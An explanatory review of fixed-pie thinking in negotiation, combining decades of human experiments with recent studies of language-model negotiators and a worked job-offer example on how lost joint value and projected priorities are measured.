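# Fixed-pie thinking in language model negotiators and mediators

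## What fixed-pie thinking is and how it can be measured

Fixed-pie thinking is the belief, in a negotiation where both sides could gain, that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A negotiator who holds it treats what is being negotiated as a pie of fixed size that can only be divided. When two people haggle over the price of a used car, one side's gain is the other's loss, because every euro the buyer saves is a euro the seller doesn't receive. But many negotiations cover several issues that the two sides seldom value equally, and sometimes both sides want the same thing without knowing it.

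Psychologists have studied fixed-pie thinking in people since the 1980s. It has come up again with large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, because developers now use them to build agents that bargain for a user or mediate between users. An agent that wrongly assumes opposed interests will still close deals, and its user may well be pleased with them. In *Mind or Message?*, a study of negotiations between language models, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a user could not detect the value lost this way by reading the transcript. To detect it, a researcher needs a setting where both sides' preferences are known.

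The vocabulary for such settings goes back to Walton and McKersie's classic study of collective bargaining. According to *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust*, they separated the distributive side of a negotiation, where the parties divide something limited, from the integrative side, where they find joint gains.

### A job offer with four issues

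A candidate and an employer have to settle salary, remote days, notice period and start date. Each issue has five evenly spaced levels, which makes 625 possible packages. Each side has a table showing how many points each level is worth to it, and neither side sees the other's table.

| Issue (first level to fifth) | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Kind of issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, low to high | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | Distributive |
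| Remote days, few to many | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 16, 12, 8, 4, 0 | Trade-off |
| Notice period, short to long | 16, 12, 8, 4, 0 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Trade-off |
| Start date, late to early | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | Compatible |

Salary is a *distributive issue* because every point one side gains is a point the other loses. Remote days and notice period are *trade-off issues*. The sides want opposite things on both, but the candidate cares more about remote days and the employer cares more about notice. One more step of remote work gives the candidate 10 points and takes 4 from the employer, while one more step of notice gives the employer 10 and takes 4 from the candidate. The start date is a *compatible issue* because both sides want the earliest one.

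Mixes like this are standard in negotiation research. *Moving outside the board room* tested whether walking helps negotiators, using the "New Recruit" exercise, which has two distributive issues, two compatible ones and four that the parties can trade. *Group Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Intergroup Negotiation Outcomes* used an engineering contract with one distributive issue, one compatible one and two that the parties can trade, the same proportions as the job offer here.

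If the two sides split every issue down the middle, the candidate gets 20 + 20 + 8 + 10 = 58 points, and so does the employer. The *joint value* of the deal, the sum of what both sides get, is 116. This compromise is even-handed, but both sides could do much better. If the candidate takes all the remote days and accepts the longest notice period, each side gives way on the issue it cares less about in return for getting its way on the one it cares more about. Negotiation researchers call this *logrolling*. If they also agree on an early start and keep the salary in the middle, each side gets 80 points.

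| Package | Candidate | Employer | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle level on every issue | 58 | 58 | 116 |
| Early start, the rest in the middle | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| Remote days traded for notice, the rest in the middle | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| The trade and the early start, salary in the middle | 80 | 80 | 160 |

No package has a joint value above 160. The joint value of any package is 72 + 6*r* + 6*n* + 10*d*, where *r*, *n* and *d* count, in steps from 0 to 4, how far remote days have moved towards the candidate, how far notice has moved towards the employer and how early the start is. Salary isn't in the formula because changing it only moves points from one side to the other. The joint value reaches 160 when *r*, *n* and *d* are all 4.

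The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. Of the 625 packages, 13 are on it. Five of these have a joint value of 160 and differ only in salary, with splits ranging from 60 points for the candidate and 100 for the employer to 100 and 60. The other eight are lopsided. For example, if the candidate gets the top salary, all the remote days, the shortest notice and the early start, the split is 116 to 20. This deal is on the frontier because any gain for the employer would hurt the candidate, even though its joint value is only 136. A deal can also miss the frontier while coming close to the maximum joint value. If the notice period in the 80–80 package is shortened by one step, the candidate gets 84 and the employer 70, for a joint value of 154, or 96% of the maximum. This deal is off the frontier because another package gives them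 90 and 70. A researcher who counts only frontier deals would score it as a failure, so a low frontier rate is a poor guide to how much value the negotiators lost.

Joint value also has a weakness, because it depends on adding two parties' utilities. The blog post *zero sum is a misnomer* argues that this requires extra assumptions, since either side's numbers can be multiplied by a constant and still describe the same preferences. In the job offer, doubling every number in the employer's table leaves the employer's preferences unchanged, but the largest total now comes from giving the employer the whole of the salary issue as well, and salary no longer looks like a constant sum. The same deals remain on the frontier. Experimenters avoid this problem by stipulating that a point is worth the same to both sides, which is reasonable in a laboratory but much less obviously so for a real candidate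 and firm.

Last, each side has a *walk-away value*, what it gets if there is no deal. If the candidate has another offer worth 40 points and the employer has a second applicant also worth 40, neither should accept less than 40. Some researchers count only the points above these values. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses, defines each side's surplus as its payoff minus its walk-away value, adds the two surpluses, and divides by the largest total surplus the scenario allows. The choice of measure matters a good deal when comparing figures across studies. The middle-of-everything deal gets 116 of 160 points, or 72.5% of the raw maximum, but only 36 of a possible 80 points of surplus, or 45%.

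### Two ways of misreading the other side

If the candidate assumes, without evidence, that the employer's table is the mirror image of their own, they will believe that the employer has 40 points at stake on salary, 40 on remote days, 16 on notice and 20 on the start date, with opposite preferences on every issue. Every package would then have a combined value of 40 + 40 + 16 + 20 = 116 points. The candidate sees 625 ways of dividing 116 points and has no reason to look for a package that is better for both sides, because under this assumption none can exist.

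The belief also makes the best deal look unattainable. A candidate who assumes the mirror-image table and values the package at 80 will calculate that it leaves the employer 36. If the candidate also knows that the employer could get more by walking away, they may never propose it. Experience does little to correct the mistake. If the two sides settle in the middle, for example, the candidate gets 58 and correctly supposes that the employer also got 58.

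The mirror image contains two separate mistakes. The *fixed-sum error* is to assume wrongly that the other side ranks the issues the same way, and therefore that no trade across issues can help both. The candidate makes this error by assuming that the employer cares more about remote days than about notice. The *incompatibility error* is to assume wrongly that the other side wants the opposite on an issue where both want the same, as when the candidate assumes that the employer wants a late start. *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995) defines the incompatibility error as a belief that interests are completely opposed when they are completely compatible.

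A negotiator can make either error without the other, and the table of packages above shows how many points each one loses. A pair that notices the shared wish for an early start but misses the trade ends at 136, a loss of 24 points. A pair that makes the trade but compromises on the start date ends at 140, a loss of 20. The two errors also seem to be separate in people. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found them to be distinct and unrelated. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) calls the failure to see fully compatible interests the "even more dramatic" of the two. This is understandable, because agreeing on an early start only requires someone to mention wanting one, while logrolling requires comparing how much each side cares about each issue.

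The fixed-sum error is a case of projection, which means filling gaps in one's picture of the other side with one's own preferences. The candidate assumes that the employer has the same priorities. In the incompatibility error, the candidate gets the direction of the employer's preference wrong. Projection would not produce this error, because a candidate who assumed that the employer wanted the same start date would be right. A language model test with only trade-off issues can therefore miss the incompatibility error, and a test with only a compatible issue can miss the fixed-sum error.

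### What a negotiator believes and what the deal is worth

Researchers can look for fixed-pie thinking in a negotiator's beliefs, by asking the negotiator what the other side wants, or in the outcome, by scoring the deal.

Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues measured the belief in *Emotions as Strategic Information* (2008). In their first experiment, 98 students bargained over computer parts with a computer-simulated buyer. The hard disk was worth up to 33 points to the student and the monitor up to 17, each with nine levels. Afterwards, the students received a copy of their own payoff chart without the points and filled in what they thought the buyer earned at each level. The researchers subtracted these guesses from the student's own points, level by level, and added up the differences. A student whose guesses exactly mirrored their own points scored 0, and a score above 0 meant that the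 student saw some room for a trade. The students also answered four direct questions about which part mattered more to the buyer.

The chart score detects when a student misjudges how much the other side cares about an issue, but not when the student misjudges which direction the other side prefers. A student who copied their own points onto the buyer without reversing them would also score 0, because every difference would be zero. This did no harm in an experiment where both issues were opposed, but for the start date in the job offer, a candidate who had understood the employer would get the same score as one who had not.

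Li and colleagues built a fuller version for language models. Their scenarios have five issues with five levels each: two trade-off issues, one distributive, one compatible, and one filler that matters little to anybody. Two models negotiate, and the researchers then freeze the transcript. Only after that does a model receive the issue list, one private table and the transcript, with a request to report the other side's top priority, its full ranking of the issues, a weight for each, any compatible issues and its walk-away value. The researchers score these answers against the true table. Separately, they score the deal against all 3,125 possible packages. Because the questions come after the deal, asking them cannot change it. (A model that had to name compatible issues halfway through might start looking for one.)

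Keeping the two measures separate matters because a poor deal does not prove a fixed-pie belief. The most direct evidence comes from studies of people. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments and notes that people sometimes settle for a worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible. For example, a negotiator may see that both sides want an early start but fail to write it into the contract.

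Other negotiators see that both sides want the same thing on an issue but pretend to disagree, so that they can "concede" it in return for something else. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) reports that participants in a simulation did this in 28% of negotiations. A candidate who acts reluctant to start early, then agrees in exchange for a higher salary, looks the same in a transcript as one who has made the incompatibility error, even though the first candidate may know that both sides want the early start.

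*"Fixed pie" a la mode* (Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft, 1995) distinguished two ways negotiators arrive at a mistaken belief. They may reason well from missing or faulty information, or they may have good information and process it badly. The paper's two experiments found that fixed-pie expectations damage deals through both kinds of error. Telling a negotiator what the other side wants should correct the first kind but not the second.

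A language model may also turn down the 80–80 package because it cannot add up its own four numbers, even if it has a good idea of what the employer wants. Zhu and colleagues measured how accurately models computed payoffs and found scores from 5.4% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for GPT-5.2, both OpenAI models.

A good deal is also weak evidence of an accurate *partner model*, the negotiator's estimate of what the other side wants and how much. Suppose the candidate and the employer each believe that the other's priorities mirror their own, and each gives way first on the issue that matters less to them. The candidate gives up the short notice period, worth at most 16, and holds out for remote days. The employer concedes remote days and holds out on the notice period. They reach the full trade even though neither has understood the other's priorities.

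Asking a model what it believes about the other side is an imperfect remedy because, as Li and colleagues concede, its answer may differ from whatever drove its moves. The answer and the deal are flawed evidence in different ways, so a claim that a model suffers from fixed-pie thinking is strongest when the answer shows the mistaken belief and the deal shows the loss expected from it.

### What a deal drawn at random would score

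In the job offer, a score of 72.5% of the maximum need not reflect any cooperation, because choosing a level for each issue at random gives the same score on average. The three counts *r*, *n* and *d* then average 2 each, and the average joint value is 72 + 12 + 12 + 20 = 116, the same as splitting every issue down the middle. A random package also includes the best start date one time in five. Even the worst packages have a joint value of 72 points, so the scale doesn't start at zero.

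So a researcher needs a baseline before calling any figure good or bad. Drawing at random from all 625 packages gives a lenient baseline, because it includes deals that one side would refuse. If each side has a walk-away value of 40, both would accept 364 of the packages. These average about 124 points, or 77% of the maximum, and 28% of them have the best start date. Refusing bad deals therefore raises the score by several points, even with no insight into the other side.

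Li and colleagues use this stricter baseline, the average over every package that both sides would accept. In their scenarios, a random acceptable package loses an average of 24.1% of the available joint value, is on the frontier 1.1% of the time, and has the best level of the compatible issue 24.8% of the time. Their headline result is that the models missed that best level in 76.6% of deals. This is about as often as a random acceptable package misses it, so the result alone is not evidence of a strong aversion to agreement.

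If negotiators who want the same start date agree on it about as often as chance would predict, that result fits negotiators who ignored the issue at least as well as it fits negotiators who were convinced they disagreed about it. Two negotiators who both want an early start, but who each think the other wants a late one, might compromise on a date in the middle. If every pair did that, the best date would appear in none of the deals, far below the one in five expected by chance. The outcome alone cannot show what the negotiators believed, so the researcher has to check what they said the other side wanted.

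### Tests in which the pie really is fixed

Much of the work on bargaining by language models uses tasks in which fixed-pie thinking is not an error. The *ultimatum game* is the simplest. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six language models on this game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The average share offered ranged from 7.5% for one model to 67.9% for another. The offers show how generous the models are, but the two shares always add up to the sum on the table, so a proposer who thinks that a dollar for the other player is a dollar lost is correct. Araujo and Uhlig also write that the models "leave money on the table", by which they mean the proposer's own payoff. When the other player accepts an over-generous offer, the proposer gets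 less and the total stays the same.

Haggling over a single price has the same structure. If a buyer would pay up to $900 and a seller would take $600, a deal at any price in between creates $300 of surplus, and the price only determines how they split it. Zhu and colleagues call such a negotiation constant-sum and separate their two price-haggling scenarios from the job offers and licensing deal, where the total can grow. Pietroni and colleagues note that people's fixed-pie perception is accurate when two parties negotiate one issue of equal value to both. The two sides can still lose the surplus by failing to agree, but that failure has other explanations, such as greed or a bluff that went too far.

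Single-price tasks are still common. The established test beds listed in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) include dialogues about goods on the classifieds site Craigslist, a simplified game of bargaining over a balloon, and a collection built from Amazon product data. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a program decides what the simulated buyer or seller will do, including the price of any offer, and a language model then puts the decision into words. A model can rank first on single-price tasks by claiming a large share for itself, and a high score doesn't measure whether it would notice that an employer also wants an early start.

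Adding issues is necessary but not always sufficient. In *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, pairs divided three kinds of campfire supplies, with three items of each kind. Each person was randomly assigned a ranking that made one kind worth five points an item, another four and the third three. When both people had the same ranking, the joint maximum was 36 points however they divided the items. When their rankings differed, it rose to 39 or 42. Of the 1,030 pairs, 257 had the same ranking, so anyone in those pairs who assumed that the other person ranked the supplies the same way was right. Even when the maximum was 42, the room for improvement was modest, because a compromise worth 36 points reached 86% of it. The same kind of compromise reaches 72.5% in the job offer, which leaves considerably more room for a mistaken belief to affect the score.

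## What experiments on people have found

Thompson and Hastie found in two studies in 1990 that most people begin a negotiation expecting the other side to want the opposite of what they want, and that many correct this assumption once the talking starts. A comparison between language models and people should account for both findings, because a model that starts with the wrong assumption and corrects it after two messages is doing roughly what a good human negotiator does.

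### The first five minutes

A companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), drew on three kinds of evidence for the starting assumption: numerical estimates, answers on rating scales, and remarks that negotiators made while thinking aloud. The first two measures have a weakness, because people may give an answer only because the questionnaire requires one. For example, a candidate who has to fill in the employer's points before anyone has spoken may copy their own table in reverse just to write something. Spontaneous remarks about the other side are harder to attribute to the questionnaire.

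Negotiators then learned quickly, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who understood the other side's interests early earned more than those who understood them later. The job offer example may show why. A candidate who hears in the second minute that the employer badly needs a long notice period can build every later offer around it, but one who hears it in the twentieth minute may already have given up the remote days.

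In the companion paper, what negotiators believed before the talks had no relationship to how well they did, but the biases they showed during the first five minutes predicted their outcomes. Thompson and Hastie found this encouraging, since it means that a novice's false assumption need not spoil the deal. But the earlier beliefs may have failed to predict outcomes because nearly everyone started with the same assumption, which then couldn't explain why some pairs did better than others.

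The five-minute result doesn't prove that the fixed-pie belief caused the outcome, either. Two people who talk openly will probably understand each other sooner and reach a better deal, so openness could produce both. Still, the result fits *Unfixing the fixed-pie* (De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, 2000), which holds that negotiators are unlikely to reach deals with joint gains if they don't revise the belief as they talk.

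It is less clear how much negotiators themselves gain from understanding the other side's interests. Thompson and Hastie found that accurate negotiators did better, but other researchers have found only a low correlation between how well people predicted the other side's interests and what they earned themselves. These results are compatible because understanding the other side does more for the joint value than for either side's share of it, so a study that scores only one side's payoff can easily miss the benefit. In the job offer, for example, a candidate who understands the employer perfectly but haggles badly over salary can reach the maximum joint value and still end up with 60 points, only 2 more than from splitting everything down the middle.

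### Deals that miss what both sides want

A substantial number of Thompson and Hastie's negotiators failed to notice an interest they shared with the other side and settled for less than they could have had. Thompson and Hrebec named this the *lose-lose effect* in their review. They defined it as a faulty belief about the other side's interests combined with a deal that fails to make use of a shared interest, so a bad deal alone is not enough to show the effect.

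*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes one of Thompson's exercises, in which pairs negotiated eight issues and both sides had exactly the same preference on two of them. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two issues.

That 39% is the share of pairs that missed the shared preference on at least one of two compatible issues, so it can't be compared directly with a miss rate for a single issue. The average miss rate per issue was between 19.5%, if no pair missed both, and 39%, if every pair that missed one also missed the other. With five levels per issue, as in the job offer, deals drawn at random would miss at least one of the two 96% of the time. Li and colleagues found a miss rate of 76.6% for language models, about twice even the higher human figure. People in this exercise clearly beat chance, while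 those models didn't, although the tasks differ, so the exact ratio means little.

Bazerman writes that even when pairs agreed on the shared preferences, the negotiators often thought they had beaten the other side on the issue. They had made the incompatibility error without losing any points, so a researcher who scores only the deals will undercount the mistaken belief. Bazerman worries that such negotiators come away with too much confidence in their powers of persuasion.

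### Who expects a fixed pie, and about what

The strength of people's fixed-pie perceptions depends on what the dispute is about. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen, 2000) compared three kinds of dispute: disputes over interests, where the parties want different things for themselves; intellective disputes, where they disagree about a problem that has a right answer; and evaluative disputes, where they disagree about values or taste. People negotiating over interests had a stronger fixed-pie perception and less motivation to cooperate than people in evaluative disputes. Intellective disputes fell in between.

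A second study found that people negotiating over interests made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes than people in either of the other two kinds of dispute, although their stronger fixed-pie belief would suggest worse deals. A third study found the same in the field. A likely reason is that people can trade one interest for another. A candidate can accept a longer notice period in return for another day working from home, but it would be strange to concede a point about what is fair in return for agreement about what is true. Since a strong fixed-pie belief can go together with a good deal, a researcher who compares two different kinds of task can't infer from better deals that the negotiators held the belief less strongly.

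The belief may also affect how people read an offer. Bazerman quotes the American congressman Floyd Spence, who reasoned during the Cold War that if an arms treaty was in the Russians' interest, "it can't be in our best interest." In 1990, the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups to judge an arms-reduction proposal, which one group understood to be from Mikhail Gorbachev and the other from Ronald Reagan. By Bazerman's account, 56% of the Gorbachev group thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, while 27% of the Reagan group thought it favoured the Soviet Union. The share who thought it favoured both sides equally was 28% in the Gorbachev group and 45% in the Reagan group.

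Bazerman treats this as a consequence of fixed-pie thinking. Governments rarely propose treaties that harm them, so it is reasonable to treat the proposer's name as evidence about whom a proposal helps. The mistake is to conclude that a proposal which helps the other side must hurt one's own. The drop from 45% to 28% is better evidence of that mistake than the more striking 56%, although even that drop could reflect ordinary suspicion of a rival.

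Most of these experiments pit one person against another, which seems to be an unfavourable arrangement. *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations* reports three studies in which people in multiparty negotiations had weaker fixed-pie perceptions than people in pairs, and behaved more integratively. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. The negotiators exchanged more information and judged the other party's interests more accurately, and teams found both trade-offs and compatible interests more often than individuals did. Teams of friends, however, judged less accurately than teams of non-friends and reached fewer deals with joint gains.

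Being a party to the dispute also seems to make compatible interests harder to see, since Thompson found that non-partisan observers were more likely than negotiators to detect them. These findings therefore don't support a single figure for how biased people are. For one model bargaining alone against another, a fair human comparison is a pair of individuals, and a comparison with teams would be misleading.

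### Value that people lose for other reasons

People also lose some of the value in a negotiation because they find it hard to keep many issues in mind at once, which has little to do with their beliefs about the other side.

In *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake*, Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed joint gains in 38,063 negotiations from many earlier studies. The number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three issues, but beyond three, more issues went with lower joint gains. They also examined the share of negotiations that ended without a deal, in 21,271 cases, and found no such effect.

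*On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (Warsitzka, 2020), a doctoral thesis, reports an earlier and smaller version of this analysis. It covered 22,914 negotiations in 217 studies and left out negotiations that ended without a deal. On average, negotiators reached about 85% of the maximum joint value. In the job offer, that would be 136 points, which a pair gets by agreeing on the early start and splitting everything else evenly. A random acceptable deal reaches 77%, so 85% is better, but by less than the figure alone might suggest.

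The thesis put the threshold at five issues and the later paper put it at three, but the thesis only tested thresholds from four to seven, so it could not have found one at three. Neither number is strong evidence about human memory. Warsitzka reports a loss of 2.33 percentage points of the maximum for each issue beyond the fifth. Judging by the equation, this figure seems to be the change in slope after a slight, statistically insignificant rise up to the fifth issue, which would make the net loss closer to 1.4 points per issue.

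An eight-issue task in one study usually differs from a three-issue task in another in more than the number of issues, so Warsitzka and colleagues ran experiments that compared five issues with nine. In one pair of payoff tables, the middle compromise is worth 94,000 points and the best deal 126,000 with either number of issues. People made more trades with nine issues, but the trades were worse. Negotiators tended to break the long list into small packages and bargain over each separately, and issues they should have traded for one another often ended up in different packages.

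In the job offer, this would happen if the two sides settled salary and remote days on Monday, and notice period and start date on Tuesday. Even if each knew exactly what the other wanted, they would never discuss trading remote days for a longer notice period. Their deal would look just like one made by two people with a fixed-pie belief. Experience helps a little with such tasks in general. In the thesis, experienced negotiators reached joint outcomes about 2.4 points higher than novices, but Warsitzka found no sign that experience reduced the harm from extra issues. The later paper found no factor that reduced it either.

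Negotiators also lose value when they are uncertain about their own payoffs. Participants in a laboratory usually get a table listing the exact value of each outcome, while a real job candidate can only guess what a remote day will be worth in two years. *Playing it safe* (Schauer, Majer and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations over certain payoffs with negotiations over payoffs that would materialise only with a given probability, in three preregistered studies with 502 participants in total. Under uncertainty, people compromised more and reached less integrative deals. They did worse even in a study where no mutual trade would have reduced the uncertainty. The opposite result was also plausible, because an uncertain payoff has to be larger to keep the same expected value, which widens the gap between important and unimportant issues and might make a trade easier to spot. Schauer and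 colleagues conclude that uncertainty makes negotiators less sensitive to differences in priorities. Such a negotiator could know that interests are not opposed and still lose value.

### How far the finding carries

Researchers have found the fixed-pie belief well beyond the original studies. Pietroni and colleagues cite seven works published between 1990 and 2003, several by researchers other than Thompson, for the view that fixed-pie perceptions lead people to bargain over shares and miss joint gains. The negotiations in Warsitzka's thesis involved undergraduates, business students and practitioners. Executives seem susceptible too. When Bazerman asked executives why they had failed to make beneficial trades in a simulation, they said they hadn't known such trades were possible.

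Much less is known about how people negotiate outside this kind of exercise. Schauer and colleagues re-analysed data on 581 experiments on negotiations with potential joint gains and screened 6,608 articles published between 1930 and 2025. They found only four studies of how uncertain outcomes affect the ability to trade across issues. Nearly everything known about fixed-pie thinking therefore comes from people who held a table of exact points. This is a limitation for anyone interested in real contracts, but less of a problem for comparisons with language models, which researchers usually test with the same kind of table.

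Economists have also found that people bargain fairly well over several issues. In a laboratory experiment in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2024), bargainers had to discover both the prices and which issues to include in the deal. They often traded the efficient set of issues even though they lacked information about individual aspects. Good agreements depended heavily on whether the rules let them make deals on bundles of issues. This fits with Warsitzka's finding about separate packages and suggests that people who must settle issues one at a time will look more biased than they are.

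The best-supported finding from experiments on people is that they start negotiations expecting the other side's interests to be opposed to their own. It is much harder to say how much value this expectation makes them lose, because people often correct it within minutes, and their later losses also depend on how many issues there are, whether they can bundle them and how sure they are of their own payoffs.

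### What a human-like bias would look like in a model

A low average score isn't enough to show that a language model has the human bias. In the job offer, a researcher could start by asking the model playing the candidate, before the first message, what the employer wants. A model with the bias would tend to answer that the employer wants a late start and cares most about the same issues as the candidate. This answer alone would be weak evidence, because people's beliefs before the talks didn't predict their results.

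Asking the model which start date the employer prefers is more informative a few messages into the talks. The researcher can ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the talks. Suppose the employer has already said that the team is short-staffed and needs someone soon. Many people would have corrected their assumption by then, and those who hadn't would go on to reach worse deals. A model with the same bias would correct itself in some runs and keep assuming the employer wants a late start in others, and the runs without the correction would end with lower joint value. If the model correctly answers that the employer wants an early start but still settles for a date in the middle, the problem is something other than this bias.

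Thompson and Hastie found that the fixed-sum error and the incompatibility error vary independently in people, and the same should be true of models. If a model wrongly assumes in one run that the employer shares its priorities, that should barely help predict whether it also gets the start date wrong. If the two errors always occur together, a more general failure is more likely, such as losing track of the other side's messages altogether.

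Errors caused by fixed-pie bias should appear even in a task with two or three issues and payoffs that are certain, where an extra issue did not significantly lower people's joint gains. A model that handles three issues perfectly but fails at eight probably has trouble with complexity rather than a fixed-pie bias. A biased model that gets the early start date should also tend to report afterwards that the employer gave way, just as people in Thompson's exercise often thought they had beaten someone who wanted the same thing.

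## The view that models assume opposed interests, as people do

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if people usually enter a negotiation expecting the other side to want the opposite of what they want, a model could have picked up that expectation. The best evidence that something like this happens comes from Li and colleagues, who describe their models' failures as characteristic of the human incompatibility error, although the models had no competitive feelings to overcome.

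### 160 negotiations

Li and colleagues built 40 scenarios, each about either a job offer or a supplier contract. Each side can gain up to 100 points across five issues, and the two sides always have different top priorities. Each side's walk-away value is 30% of its maximum. Models from two families negotiated every scenario four times, so that each family played each side once under an instruction to describe its priorities truthfully and once with permission to misrepresent them. On every turn, a model sent a message, proposed a complete package, and stated whether it accepted the other side's last offer.

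Of the 160 pairs, 154 (96.2%) reached a deal, and the talks took about six turns on average. But only one deal (0.7%) was on the Pareto frontier. The pairs lost an average of 20.5% of the available joint value, and 76.6% of deals missed the best level of the compatible issue, a far higher rate than among people in Thompson's exercise. Lying doesn't explain much of the loss, because pairs with permission to mislead lost 21.6% and honest pairs lost 19.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

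Li and colleagues count only deals that lie exactly on the frontier, whereas *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of buying and selling by language models, allows a 5% margin around it. By that measure, Claude reached the frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. The missed compatible issue is stronger evidence that the models assume opposed interests, because the two sides only had to notice that they agreed.

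### What a model believed after reading the talks

After freezing the transcripts, Li and colleagues asked a model to read each one and report what the other side wanted. They ran nine versions of this probe for each side of all 160 negotiations, or 2,880 probes in total. In the basic version, the model takes the place of one negotiator and sees that negotiator's private table.

In this version, the reader correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among five issues. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9% of the time. Its estimate of the other side's walk-away value was off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its average confidence barely differed between cases where it had the top priority right (0.537) and wrong (0.520).

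The reader also wasn't simply copying its own preferences. The two sides never had the same top priority, so a reader that always assumed they did would have scored zero instead of 51.2%. But the reader could still have relied on its own preferences whenever the transcript left it unsure, and Li and colleagues designed a separate test to check for this.

### Same transcript, different payoff table

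The ideal test of projection would change only what the reader wants. This is awkward when the reader is a negotiator, because the transcript could show it fighting hard for remote days when its new table gives them little value. Li and colleagues therefore told the reader that it was an uninvolved analyst with its own stake in deals of this kind, so that they could change its table without contradicting the transcript.

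In the job offer example, two analysts might read the same talks and be asked whether the employer cares more about the notice period or remote days. One analyst's own table favours the notice period, as the employer's does, while the other's favours remote days. Neither analyst's table is evidence of the employer's priorities, so both should give the same answer.

The models did not assume opposed interests in the test. The model acting as analyst correctly named a side's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own table gave the issues the same weights as that side's table, but only 51.6% of the time when its priorities ran the other way. The difference is 15 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). The analyst's full ranking of the issues also shifted.

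In a third version, which made the reader an analyst but left the table unchanged, accuracy was 53.8%. Matching priorities therefore raised accuracy by about 13 points, while opposed priorities lowered it by only about 2, probably because the negotiators' top priorities already differed and projection was causing errors before the researchers changed anything. Most of the 15-point gap consists of correct answers that the analyst got by projecting. Li and colleagues warn that a test whose characters have similar preferences will make models look better at understanding others than they are.

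The reader was much less sensitive to other irrelevant changes. Rewriting one side's messages in an assertive rather than accommodating tone, with the same offers, changed accuracy on the top priority by 5.3 points. Describing that side as senior or junior did not affect this accuracy, but the senior label raised the reader's estimate of the walk-away value by about one point.

The projection result closely matches an older explanation of the human bias. In *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, Bottom and Paese (1997) argue that people's fixed-sum perceptions come from the same process as the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views. Assuming similarity can lead someone to expect conflict. For example, a candidate who thinks the employer also cares most about remote days will expect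 a fight over them and see nothing to trade.

On this account, models make the fixed-sum error in the same way people do, and the projection test is the best evidence for this. It shows that a model's own stake affects its beliefs about the other side's priorities when nothing about the other side has changed.

### The missed compatible issue

Projection can't explain the incompatibility error, in which the models missed the compatible issue. The analyst's own table made almost no difference to how often it recognised that issue, which was 34.1% of the time with matching priorities and 35.3% with opposed ones. The rate was between 34% and 40% in all eight versions that asked what the other side wanted.

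It isn't clear that the reader believed there was a conflict over the start date. Li and colleagues asked it to list any issues it thought were compatible, so it could have left the start date off because it thought the employer wanted a late start or because it had no idea what the employer wanted. The 36.9% is also hard to judge because some of it may reflect guessing. A reader that named one issue at random would be right 20% of the time, and one that named two would be right 40%. The study doesn't report how often the reader listed an opposed issue as compatible, so we can't tell how much of the 36.9% was guessing.

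The deals are just as ambiguous. The pairs agreed on the best level of the compatible issue about as often as chance would predict, which fits negotiators who overlooked it, but overlooking it can't fully explain the result. In the job offer, a candidate who keeps asking for an early start will get it, because the employer has no reason to refuse. The date can only end up in the middle if one of them offers or accepts a later start than they want. A negotiator might do this as a concession because they think the other side wants a late start, or because conceding a little on every issue seems fair. The sequence of offers could help separate these explanations by showing who first moved away from the shared optimum and what they asked for in return.

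The link between beliefs and deals is also weak. Li and colleagues divided the deals by how accurately the reader had described the other side. Deals with more accurate descriptions lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the others lost 21.3%. The first group had the best level of the compatible issue in 24 of 90 deals (26.7%) and the second in 12 of 64 (18.8%), a gap that could well be chance. In people, by contrast, the biases they showed in the first five minutes predicted how well they did. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models with an accurate picture of the other side often bargained no better.

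The study therefore gives good evidence that a model projects its own priorities onto others, but little evidence that it assumes conflict where the parties share interests.

### One reader for every transcript

A single model read the transcripts and answered all 2,880 probes, which limits the conclusions. Each negotiation had one model from each family, so the reader can have been the same model as the negotiator in at most half of the cases. In the others, a different model answered as the negotiator. Li and colleagues find no significant difference between the reader as negotiator (51.2%) and the reader as uninvolved analyst (53.8%), and infer that having negotiated a deal gives no advantage in understanding it. But the same model read the same transcript in both roles, so in neither could it draw on anything a negotiator had worked out privately during the talks.

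A similar problem affects another of the study's main results. When the reader predicted what the other side thought the reader's top priority was, its answer matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though such beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are better at following the conversation than at inferring what the speaker is thinking. But the same model produced both the prediction and the reported belief from the same transcript, so some of the agreement probably reflects the model's consistency with itself.

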